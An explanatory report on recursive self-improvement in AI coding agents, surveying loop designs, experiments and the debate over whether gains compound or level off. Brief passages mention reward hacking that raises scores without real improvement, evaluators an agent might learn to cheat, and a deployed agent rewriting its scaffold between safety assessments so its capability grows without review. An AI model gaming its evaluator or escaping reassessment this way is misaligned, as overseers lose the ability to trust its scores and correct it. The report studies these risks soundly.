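# Recursive self-improvement in AI development tools: when the feedback loop compounds, levels off or undermines itself

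## What it means for a development tool to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes itself in ways that affect how well it makes later changes. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965, in which machines design better machines, and the idea remained theoretical for decades. It has since taken a practical form in software development, because the tools that write programs are largely made of programs. A coding agent, an AI system that reads code, edits it and runs commands with little supervision, can also edit its own code. AI companies also use such tools to build the models that the next tools will run on.

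### The parts of the loop

A coding agent is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers called weights. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so the agent also needs a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the software that contains its instructions, tools and memory and controls what happens next. Many self-improvement experiments leave the weights frozen and change only the scaffold, which a person can read line by line.

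A loop needs an improver, which proposes changes, and an evaluator, which decides whether a change counts as an improvement. The improver may be the agent itself or a separate model that never changes. The evaluator can be a set of tests, a benchmark, another model acting as judge, or a person. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) treats the source of the feedback, its form (such as a score or an error log), and the criterion for keeping a change as separate design choices.

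The simplest criterion is to keep a change if the score improves and discard it otherwise. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, applies this to the code that trains a small language model. An agent edits the code, trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the edit only if the model's error on validation data falls. According to Phil Schmid's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 700 such experiments produced about 20 changes that transferred, and cut the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an older model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

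Other loops keep an archive of earlier versions and can start the next edit from any of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, store every variant that runs, including poor ones. They pick the next version to edit at random, with odds that rise with its score and fall with the number of working descendants it already has. Under their formula, a version that matches the average score of the top three but has four descendants gets a weight of 0.10, while one with no descendants that scores 0.2 lower gets about 0.12. The loop therefore keeps returning to neglected branches, which is useful when a promising line goes wrong. In one of their runs, an agent that judged research papers over-corrected a bias and began accepting 94 per cent of them. Its accuracy fell to 52 per cent, from 61 per cent two generations earlier, but the better version was still in the archive.

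Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, compress all this into one line:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

In round k, the improver I takes X, which is everything open to change, and the feedback Φ, and returns the next version of X. The improver's role includes evaluating changes and keeping them. X can improve over many rounds while the improver stays the same. The loop becomes recursive when the improver is itself among the things that change.

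### One round, step by step

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. Its example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches, or edits to a program, without testing them. The remedy could be a small script.

The agent reads the records of its failed tasks and finds that many of its patches broke the project's existing tests. It writes a script that finds a project's tests, runs them and prints the failures, and it adds a line to its own instructions requiring the script before every submission. The evaluator then gives the old and new versions the same held-out test, whose tasks and results the improver never sees. If, for example, the old version solves 40 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 46, with no losses on other kinds of work,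 the loop saves the new version. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

The next round starts with an agent that has the script and, as intended, solves more of its users' tasks. Suppose it now rewrites its own file-search tool. It runs the script on its own code, finds a bug that would have wasted the round, and fixes it. The script gained in one round has improved the change made in the next. If a separate, fixed model without access to the script had been proposing the changes, the agent's task scores would have risen just the same, but the next proposal would have been no better than the last.

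### Retrying, improving, and getting better at improving

An agent that fails a test, edits its patch and tries again is spending more effort on one task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of extra computation from learning that changes the state of the system. The extra computation usually leaves nothing behind once the task ends. By this distinction, a script the agent saves for later tasks is a lasting improvement, while a reminder to run the tests on the current patch only adds effort to the task at hand.

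Lasting improvements in task performance are now fairly easy to produce. Schmid cites an agent that worked on the scaffold of a model named Kimi K3 for 17 hours, using about $50 of computing, and raised its benchmark score from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks. The gain came from better retries, loop detection and process handling. He points out that the report does not show whether the updated system had become better at finding its next change.

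Only that last ability makes a loop recursive, and it needs its own measurement. Zhang and colleagues measured it by separating the part of each program that solved tasks from the part that rewrote the program, the improver. They first ran the programs on judging papers and on designing rewards for simulated robots. Then they moved the parts to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and allowed fifty rounds of changes with the improver held fixed. The median gain in grading accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.620 when they moved only the evolved improver, 0.100 when they moved only the evolved task-solver, and 0 when they moved neither.

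This is good evidence that an improver can get better separately from the thing it improves, though the gap overstates the effect a little. The untouched agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning to submit answers correctly. The task-solver's result also varied widely over five runs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.560.

Coding tools are a special case because the agent uses coding both to do its job and to change itself. Getting better at the job should therefore also make it better at improving itself, an advantage that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not have. The carry-over is imperfect, however. Liu and colleagues cite work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another self-editing coding agent, in which an agent's current score could differ from how well its descendants performed.

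*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for robots that applies just as well to software. An improver that has learned from earlier repairs must outperform its earlier version on new failures, given the same starting material and budget. It must then use what it learned to produce a new improver that outperforms both its parent and a version revised without that knowledge. Few experiments attempt the second comparison.

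### What can change, and what a person still decides

Self-improving systems differ in which of their parts they can change. The parts that stay fixed are usually where people keep control.

| What changes | Example | What stays fixed | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Promptbreeder evolves task prompts and the prompts that rewrite them | The procedure for changing the rewriting prompts | Pu and colleagues |
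| Scaffold code and tools | Hyperagents rewrite their task-solver and their improver | The model, tasks, evaluator, budget and, in the main runs, the choice of which version to edit | Zhang and colleagues |
| Weights | STaR trains a model on its own reasoning | The recipe for generating, filtering and training | Luo and colleagues |
| Training data | Absolute Zero invents reasoning tasks and trains on them | The running of code to check answers | Liu and colleagues |
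| The evaluator | The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its judges along with its agents | Known correct answers that govern when a new judge may replace an old one | Liu and colleagues |
| The research process | A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model with no person in the loop | The objective and the range of options to search | Chen and colleagues |

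The last row comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), one of two surveys from that year with the same main title. It sorts 1,250 papers by what improves: the system's behaviour in use (393 papers), its weights through training (340), its evaluator (318) or AI research itself (139), with 60 more on theory and safety. It also sorts them by who validates the improvement. A person may review every change ("in the loop"), may audit results and control release while an automatic signal handles the rest of the validation ("on the loop"), or may be absent. Nearly all the papers fall in the "on the loop" group. The count includes companies' internal work only if they publish it, so the most advanced loops may well be missing.

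The other survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* by Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), divides the field by purpose into the automated design of AI infrastructure and the repair and optimisation of existing systems. It compares loops by what they update, what feedback they use, what later versions inherit and what control remains outside the loop. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes, but that reliable acceleration remains unproven.

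### Competing definitions

Much of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has arrived comes from different definitions of the term. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, distinguish the common ones in a 2026 note published by METR. Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term whenever a model's capabilities help improve models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic require a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and chose to measure the strength of the feedback instead.

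Even one author can use the term "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate. A company whose own coding agents make its engineers faster each year could meet the prosaic definition while remaining far from the maximalist one.

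Technical authors set still other thresholds for recursive self-improvement. For Pu and colleagues, an agent that saves an instruction to run tests changes only how it does its job. An agent that adopts a new rule for choosing training examples changes how it learns, but not how it revises such rules. They count an agent as recursive when it changes the procedure for revising those rules and then uses the new procedure. Schmid asks that the system also raise the standard of its own evaluator without gaining the ability to cheat it. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that change the criteria or machinery of improvement with no fixed outside anchor. STOP is a program that rewrites its own code for improving code. Its developers declined to call it full recursive self-improvement because its language model stayed frozen. *MMLA-RSI* (2026) counts it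 as a precedent anyway, because each improver produces the next.

This report uses an intermediate definition of recursive self-improvement: a loop in which a system's lasting changes to itself also affect, for better or worse, how well it makes later changes. A loop can qualify even if the model's weights are frozen or a person approves each change. A system that makes better and better products while its own ability to improve them stays fixed does not qualify. The definition does not require improvement to accelerate, because whether it does should be settled by evidence.

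### Three ways the loop can go

Suppose every round takes the same effort. If the gains are 2 points, then 3, then 4.5, the loop is compounding, because each improvement makes the next one larger. If they are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the loop is levelling off, and if the pattern continues, the total gain will never exceed 8 points. A self-undermining loop keeps changes that lower its real performance, its ability to improve or its ability to tell good changes from bad. This can be hard to notice, because the recorded score may keep rising.

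A loop can be recursive and still level off. Liu and colleagues report a controlled comparison on MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises its data, scaffold and weights. From the same starting point, the second term of work gained 7.2 points with a revised improver and 4.9 with the original. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gain per term shrank on both paths. The cost of revising the improver was counted separately, so its advantage per dollar is smaller than it looks. The shrinking gains are not conclusive evidence that self-improvement is levelling off, since any score with a maximum must flatten as it nears the top.

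Whether a loop compounds or levels off depends first on how much each gain strengthens the improver and how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Experiments can check whether later versions of a coding tool that rewrites itself are better at rewriting. The risk that a tool damages itself depends on whether anyone can prove a change safe before making it, whether tests still measure the right thing after the tool has made thousands of attempts to pass them, and how a model changes when it learns from its own output. Self-improvement also raises the practical questions of how to replace a tool while people depend on it and whether the people who check the changes can keep up with the system that makes them.

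## The argument that gains compound

The case for compounding starts with I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

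Modern versions of the argument rest on three premises:

1. Designing AI systems is a task that AI systems can do.
2. A better AI system does this task better.
3. Each gain feeds back into the work before the next improvement becomes too hard to find.

If all three are true, each round brings a larger gain than the last, or a similar gain sooner. Good gave reasons for the first two. He did not ask whether improvements get harder to find, and most of the later debate is about that.

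Zhang and colleagues' test of evolved improvers showed that coding agents already meet a modest version of the first two premises. The test ran for fifty rounds on one task, so it cannot show how long such gains last.

### Why an AI that builds AI differs from other tools

People have long used tools to make better tools. Engineers design computer chips on computers, and programmers use compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, to build new compilers. These tools save their users a lot of time, but the users still supply the ideas, and a new tool does not make them cleverer.

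A tool can also improve itself once and then stop. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster. A programmer who runs it on its own code gets a faster compiler, but the new compiler makes exactly the same optimisations as the old one, so a second pass produces the same compiler again.

The argument that gains compound depends on the improver itself getting better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, coined the term "seed AI" for an extreme case. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help, perhaps starting from very little intelligence. In *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that artificial minds could have fundamental advantages over evolved ones, above all in improving themselves.

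Yudkowsky supports this in his 2013 paper by comparing AI with human history. People reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in further progress, but could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours has been. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 when he said that until now, people outside a technology have had to come up with the ideas for improving it.

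Today's loops fit this description to different degrees. A coding agent that rewrites its scaffold still gets its ideas from a model with frozen weights. When a company uses one model to help train the next, the model that supplies the ideas changes too.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. Here AI₀ stands for the human designers and AI₁ for the first system more intelligent than its makers. If AI₁ is better at design by the same proportion as it is more intelligent, it can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least that proportion. AI₂ can then build AI₃, and after enough steps the result is far beyond human ability, unless something stops the systems from using their abilities.

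The philosopher Chalmers identified the argument's "most crucial assumption" as the idea that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. If this holds and each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, ability passes 100 times the starting level after 49 generations. If instead the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

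Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also shows that the argument works without any general notion of intelligence. It needs some ability that increases a system's power to create systems with more of that ability, and one of his candidates is programming. This version applies most directly to coding tools, but growth in programming ability would bring growth in, say, scientific reasoning only if the two abilities rise together.

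Chalmers argues that returns stay proportionate by pointing out that fairly small differences in ability between people seem to produce huge differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example is good evidence that talented designers matter, but weak evidence about diminishing returns, because it compares two people facing the same problem and does not show how much harder the next problem becomes once someone has solved the first.

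The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. "Ten per cent more intelligent" therefore means little unless it is tied to a practical result. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure improvements in AI software by their effect on the ability to do further AI research.

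### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper treats self-improvement as an investment, in which an AI system puts mental work into improving itself and gains capacity for more mental work in return. He illustrates the possible outcomes with a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of k new ones. If k is below one, the reaction dies down unless an outside source keeps adding neutrons, and if k is above one, the reaction grows.

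In the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k (the average number of new fissions each fission caused) was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration, not as an argument that AI must behave like uranium. It shows why the speed of the return matters as well as its size.

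Yudkowsky compares an investment that multiplies a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1 per cent an hour. With constant reinvestment, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. The speed of reinvestment matters for software too. An AI system that waits for a new chip factory benefits only after years, whereas one that edits its own code might benefit the same day. Small, frequent edits could therefore outpace rare breakthroughs, provided that useful edits do not run out.

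Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the gains might not run out soon. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by blind trial and error, and the fossil record shows no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. The improved brains didn't help natural selection produce the next ones. If a process that never got better at improving brains could still make steady progress, he argues, a designer that improves with every success should accelerate.

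This evidence is indirect, and Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to quantify. Engineers do not improve software in the way that evolution improved brains, and even if the difficulty of improving intelligence rose slowly up to the human level, it could rise steeply beyond it. He replies that nobody has given a reason why the difficulty should jump just past the human level, and that human thinking is visibly far from optimal. That seems a fair reply to anyone who assumes a sudden jump, though the rise could also steepen gradually.

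Yudkowsky's argument also requires less capability than Good's, which assumes a machine that surpasses people at everything. For Yudkowsky, a system that is excellent at computer science but poor at, for example, persuading people could still start the process. He expects a system that improves itself without outside help either to get stuck or to grow rapidly, with few cases in between. That prediction does not cover companies where people and AI systems improve models together, because people there can keep the process moving when the AI gets stuck.

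### More research from the same chips

Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate. Their scenario begins when AI systems can do every task in AI research. They assume the supply of chips never grows, in order to answer the objection that AI progress depends on chips and factories take years to build.

The loop works through efficiency. When researchers find an algorithm that halves the computing needed to run an AI system, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If those copies do AI research, the research workforce doubles. The workforce could also be large from the start, because training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train such a model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this would rise to many millions within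 a few years.

Those copies may not each equal a human expert. If the first fully capable systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to close this gap soon afterwards.

A toy model shows how the loop might speed up or slow down. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency. Each later doubling needs more papers than the one before, but there are also more researchers to write them.

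| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers | If each doubling needs 3 times as many papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 6 papers, 3 months |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 papers, about 1.1 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, but progress still accelerates in one of them because the workforce doubles each time while the work needed rises by only half. The loop speeds up if the work needed less than doubles each time and slows down if it more than doubles. If the work exactly doubles, progress stays exponential.

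The model leaves out improvements in the quality of each researcher, which would strengthen the loop. It also treats a thousand researchers working for a day as equal to one working for a thousand days. This overstates the speed of the accelerating case, because real researchers duplicate each other's efforts and have to wait for results.

Waiting for experiments and training runs is the more serious problem. New ideas need experiments, which use the same limited chips, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson accept that both would slow the loop, but argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so these could speed up as well. This is plausible but incomplete, because a company that uses the saved computing power to train a larger model can't also use it to shorten the training run.

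### Compounding without research judgement

Eth and Davidson's scenario requires AI systems that can do all of the research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that gains could compound even if AI systems did much less of it.

Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Favaro and Clark write that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI systems are now good at this. Even if these systems never learn to judge which problems are worth pursuing, people could spend most of their time choosing directions while AI did the rest. Each person would then direct far more work than before. Favaro and Clark conclude that even this "conservative reading" implies "compounding acceleration".

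The argument that gains compound also requires each hour of human judgement to keep directing more and more work. Suppose choosing directions takes 5 per cent of a researcher's time. If AI takes over the other 95 per cent, the researcher can direct up to 20 times as much work, but that gain happens only once.

This could happen, because someone who asks an agent to fix a single fault today might ask a later one to run a year-long research programme with a request that takes little more time to write. But if bigger projects need proportionately more human judgement, the acceleration will stop near the 20-fold limit. Favaro and Clark acknowledge the general problem, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. They report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

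They also suspect that AI systems will acquire judgement, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. That would raise or remove the limit, but the argument about routine work was supposed to hold without this prediction. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark said he expects AI progress to speed up "rather than stay the same, or diminish".

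### What defenders of the argument do not claim

Few proponents of this argument expect infinite growth. Some equations for self-improvement reach infinity in a finite time, but according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone in the field believes this will happen. The serious claim is that growth could follow such a curve over a wide range of abilities before it flattens. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, and Eth and Davidson note that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms. Nobody knows how far those limits lie above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. A follow-up to Eth and Davidson's work, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tries to model that distance.

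Defenders of this argument do not generally treat the outcome as inevitable. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or the AI systems themselves might choose not to build more capable successors. Favaro and Clark write that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

Even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling in software quality could still take longer than the last. Progress might nevertheless be very fast for a while. In one of their examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer, yet software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

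The argument that gains compound depends mainly on the premise that each gain outweighs the rising difficulty of the next. Full automation would prove that AI can do AI research, but it wouldn't settle whether this premise is true. Eth and Davidson conclude from past software progress that it probably is, with wide uncertainty. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the premise and calls the growth that the argument assumes scientifically implausible.

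## The argument that gains level off

An AI system could be excellent at improving AI and still run out of good improvements to make. People who expect self-improvement to level off can therefore accept that AI systems will do much of the work of AI research. Like Thorstad, they doubt that AI systems will improve fast enough to keep making gains as further gains become harder to find.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this case in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He agrees that AI models now help build their successors, but he expects friction to absorb so much of the benefit that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Linear progress would bring a similar gain every year, which is slower than compounding but not a plateau.

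### The easy improvements come first

A sensible engineer fixes the biggest problem first. Suppose a coding tool takes 100 seconds to answer a request, and removing its five main delays would save 30, 15, 8, 4 and 2 seconds. Each fix saves about half as much as the one before, even if the engineer's skill never changes. An engineer who worked twice as fast would reach the last fix sooner, but it would still save only 2 seconds. Larger gains would require removing delays that nobody had noticed, or a new design.

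Lambert thinks AI companies are now making the easy improvements. He says that in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for over 90 per cent of the challenge. He also points out that the bottom of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a year of fast progress does not prove that progress is compounding. It does not prove that a slowdown is coming either.

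New approaches can make more easy gains available. Lambert's examples are the very large models of 2023 and the reasoning models that followed, which use more computation on each answer. He doubts that AI systems will find the next such approach. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese report of a panel discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten has a similar worry. O'Neill compares AI progress to the improvement of computer chips, which looked smooth but depended on many separate breakthroughs. If AI now needs a breakthrough that current AI cannot make, progress could stall.

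Patel (2026), the podcaster who hosted that panel, has come to the opposite view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Part of his reason is how fast AI has advanced in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. That progress weakens the claim that AI systems can only refine existing ideas. It is less clear that the skill carries over to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

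### Steps that do not speed up

Lambert's second kind of friction is Amdahl's law, applied to adding agents. A researcher who moves from one coding agent to three or four gains a lot. Fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day.

The benefit of adding agents shrinks quickly when people must still do part of the work. If people must do a tenth of a project and agents can split the rest evenly, 4 agents make the project about 3 times as fast, 40 make it about 8 times as fast, and 400 make it just under 10 times as fast. Real agents would probably do worse, because copies of similar models tend to try similar things. They also compete for computing power, and people decide how to allocate it.

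Lambert wrote in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of agents working "fairly productively". Companies can evidently organise far more agents than one person could direct by hand. But Lambert's argument depends on how much the last thousand agents added, which cannot be inferred from the total number of agents.

Some benefits may also arrive only once. Better software can let a laboratory run twice as many experiments a week, but the pace then stays at that level unless the extra experiments lead to another doubling. Lambert (2026) expects most engineering gains to be of this one-off kind. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he predicted that AI systems would surpass people at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but he did not expect this to make the models themselves "dramatically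 different in nature".

### Each change gets harder to make safely

A leading AI model has to do many things well, and a change that improves its coding may damage its writing. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. Lambert argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system, which is harder.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts in a system. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Good design prevents most of these conflicts, and AI agents may be better than people at keeping track of the rest. Changes still take more work as a system becomes more complex, but how much more depends on the design and the agents.

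Lambert borrows the term "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI, because the number of patents depends on law and business habits as well as ideas, and because inventing things did not make human inventors smarter.

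### Hanson's many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion since 2008, when he debated it with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. In that debate, later published as a book, Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools improve its other tools. In 2014, he asked on his blog Overcoming Bias how one AI project could improve its software so much faster than the rest of the world, which is also trying.

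Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised parts. He thinks a system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good parts, so "there's no one place to improve it". In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and getting many details right mattered more.

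In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson cited research on many fields which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from large numbers of small innovations. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human knowledge and outplayed its predecessors, as a counterexample. Hanson replied that one big advance should change our expectations no more than one big earthquake does. He wrote that two in a row would be stronger evidence, and so would records showing that citations are more concentrated in a few papers in machine learning than in other fields.

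Language models have since weakened part of this argument. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson as writing that overall design had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research. The Transformer appeared a year later, and this single design now underlies systems that write code, translate and solve mathematical problems. One training run can improve all these abilities, so there is now something close to a single place to improve them. Even so, turning the Transformer into today's models took years of smaller improvements, much as Hanson would expect.

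Hanson's objection was also limited to a *local* explosion, in which one small project outgrows the whole world within weeks. He accepted that smarter machines could greatly speed up economic growth. Small innovations can also compound if AI systems find them quickly enough, which is how Favaro and Clark expect acceleration to happen. Hanson's evidence therefore bears more on whether one project would pull far ahead than on whether the gains would level off.

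### A capped score has to flatten

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give the levelling-off argument a mathematical form. They consider a coding agent that revises its work over and over, with a quality score that cannot exceed 1. If V₀ is the starting score and η₁, η₂ and so on are the guaranteed average gains in each round, then:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

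An agent's total gain cannot exceed the gap between its starting score and the maximum score. If the maximum is 1, an agent that starts at 0.4 can improve by 0.1 at most six times. It can keep improving for ever only if its gains shrink towards zero. For example, if the first gain is 0.3 and each later gain is half the one before, the total approaches 0.6.

This result is certain but limited. It does not show when gains will slow, and a loop could make tiny gains for fifty rounds before a large one. It also applies only to scores with a maximum, such as the share of tasks an agent solves. The number of requests a program handles per second has no obvious maximum. Neither does the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run, at least until it reaches physical limits, and Eth and Davidson's argument for compounding depends on that number.

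Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect progress on uncapped measures to flatten too, because an agent may fit too closely to a fixed set of tests, the remaining errors may become harder to fix, and reward hacking may raise the score without improving the software. They do not claim to have proved that progress will flatten.

### Fixed and growing sets of changes

The argument depends mainly on whether the set of changes an agent could produce with its current model and scaffold stays fixed or grows. If the set stays fixed and quality has a ceiling, gains must level off as the agent uses up the available changes. If the set keeps growing, the agent may avoid the slowdown.

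They give the example of an agent working with a flaky test, which passes or fails unpredictably. The agent cannot tell whether its patches work, so it writes a small script that isolates the fault. Later rounds can use the script to check patches that earlier rounds could not. The set of reachable changes has grown, although the model is the same. If the agent had tried again with the same tools, it would only have searched the old set more thoroughly.

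A growing set of tools makes it possible to avoid levelling off but does not guarantee it. Even if an agent acquires a new tool in every round, each gain could be half as large as the last, and progress would level off. To avoid this, its gains would have to stay above some positive minimum forever. That is impossible on a score with a maximum of 1, so the agent would also need a measure of quality with no upper limit.

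The distinction is hard to apply because nobody can list every change an agent could reach, and the boundary between using that set of changes and enlarging it is blurred. For instance, writing a test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running the test can have the same effect as gaining a new tool.

### What frozen weights guarantee

It may seem that an agent with frozen weights must level off smoothly, since its underlying model never gets better. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion from two assumptions:

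1. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes without altering the weights.
2. For any given weights, there is a best quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

Together these imply an eventual ceiling, but progress towards it may be uneven. An agent might score 0.5 for ten rounds, then write itself a better debugging tool and jump to 0.7. Someone who saw only the first ten rounds could wrongly conclude that the loop had levelled off.

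The proof depends mostly on the second assumption, which supplies the ceiling. Nobody has measured how high that ceiling is for any model. One result the paper cites fits the idea. Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process, which beat fixed procedures when the model was strong but lost to them when the model was of medium strength. A scaffold seems to help only as far as the model can use it.

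AI companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new safety assessments around training. A deployed agent that rewrites its scaffold between two assessments could become more capable without triggering a new one.

A loop that retrains its model, as AI companies do when they build the next one, can raise the ceiling, though perhaps not indefinitely. At the panel discussion that 张 reported, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that a base model eventually stops improving with further training, so developers start again with a new one.

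### Evidence from real coding work

To see whether agents level off in practice, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two models 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in public software projects. Agents had four rounds to fix each fault. After the first round, some agents received no information about their previous attempt, some received their previous patch, and some received the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition, for a total of 1,650 runs. The score was the share of a task's tests that passed.

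| Model | Average gain, first revision | Second revision | Third revision | Tasks solved, by type of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 44–49% |
| Claude Sonnet (stronger) | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 85–89% |

The gains shrank for both models, and most revisions did not change the score. The choice of model mattered far more than another round of work. The experiment was too small to tell whether the type of feedback made a difference.

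The shrinking gains are weak evidence that the agents had run out of improvements they could make. Solved tasks count as zero gain in every later round, so the average gain falls as the agents solve more tasks and only the harder ones remain. The loop also stopped as soon as a task passed, so there is no record of what further revisions would have done. More importantly, the agents were fixing other people's software and did not carry improvements to themselves from one task to the next. The experiment shows diminishing returns to retrying, but a recursive loop might behave differently.

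The same team also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session was a run of commits, or saved sets of changes, made less than four hours apart with an AI model as co-author. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed per commit declined. On the fitted curve, each commit was about 77 per cent as large as the one before.

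Human programmers show a similar pattern. In 9,395 sessions from before the company used AI tools, each commit was about 86 per cent as large as the one before. People usually make the big changes first and then polish, so shrinking edits do not show that an agent has reached a limit. The number of lines changed is also a poor guide to quality, since a one-line fix can matter more than a thousand new lines.

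Comparing models could have supported the theory more directly, because if a stronger model can reach more good changes, more of its code should be kept. By the team's measure, however, about 55 per cent of the code was kept in sessions with either Claude Opus or the less capable Claude Sonnet. The team suspects the measure was too crude, because developers may have given Opus harder work. The cause of the levelling off remains unsettled.

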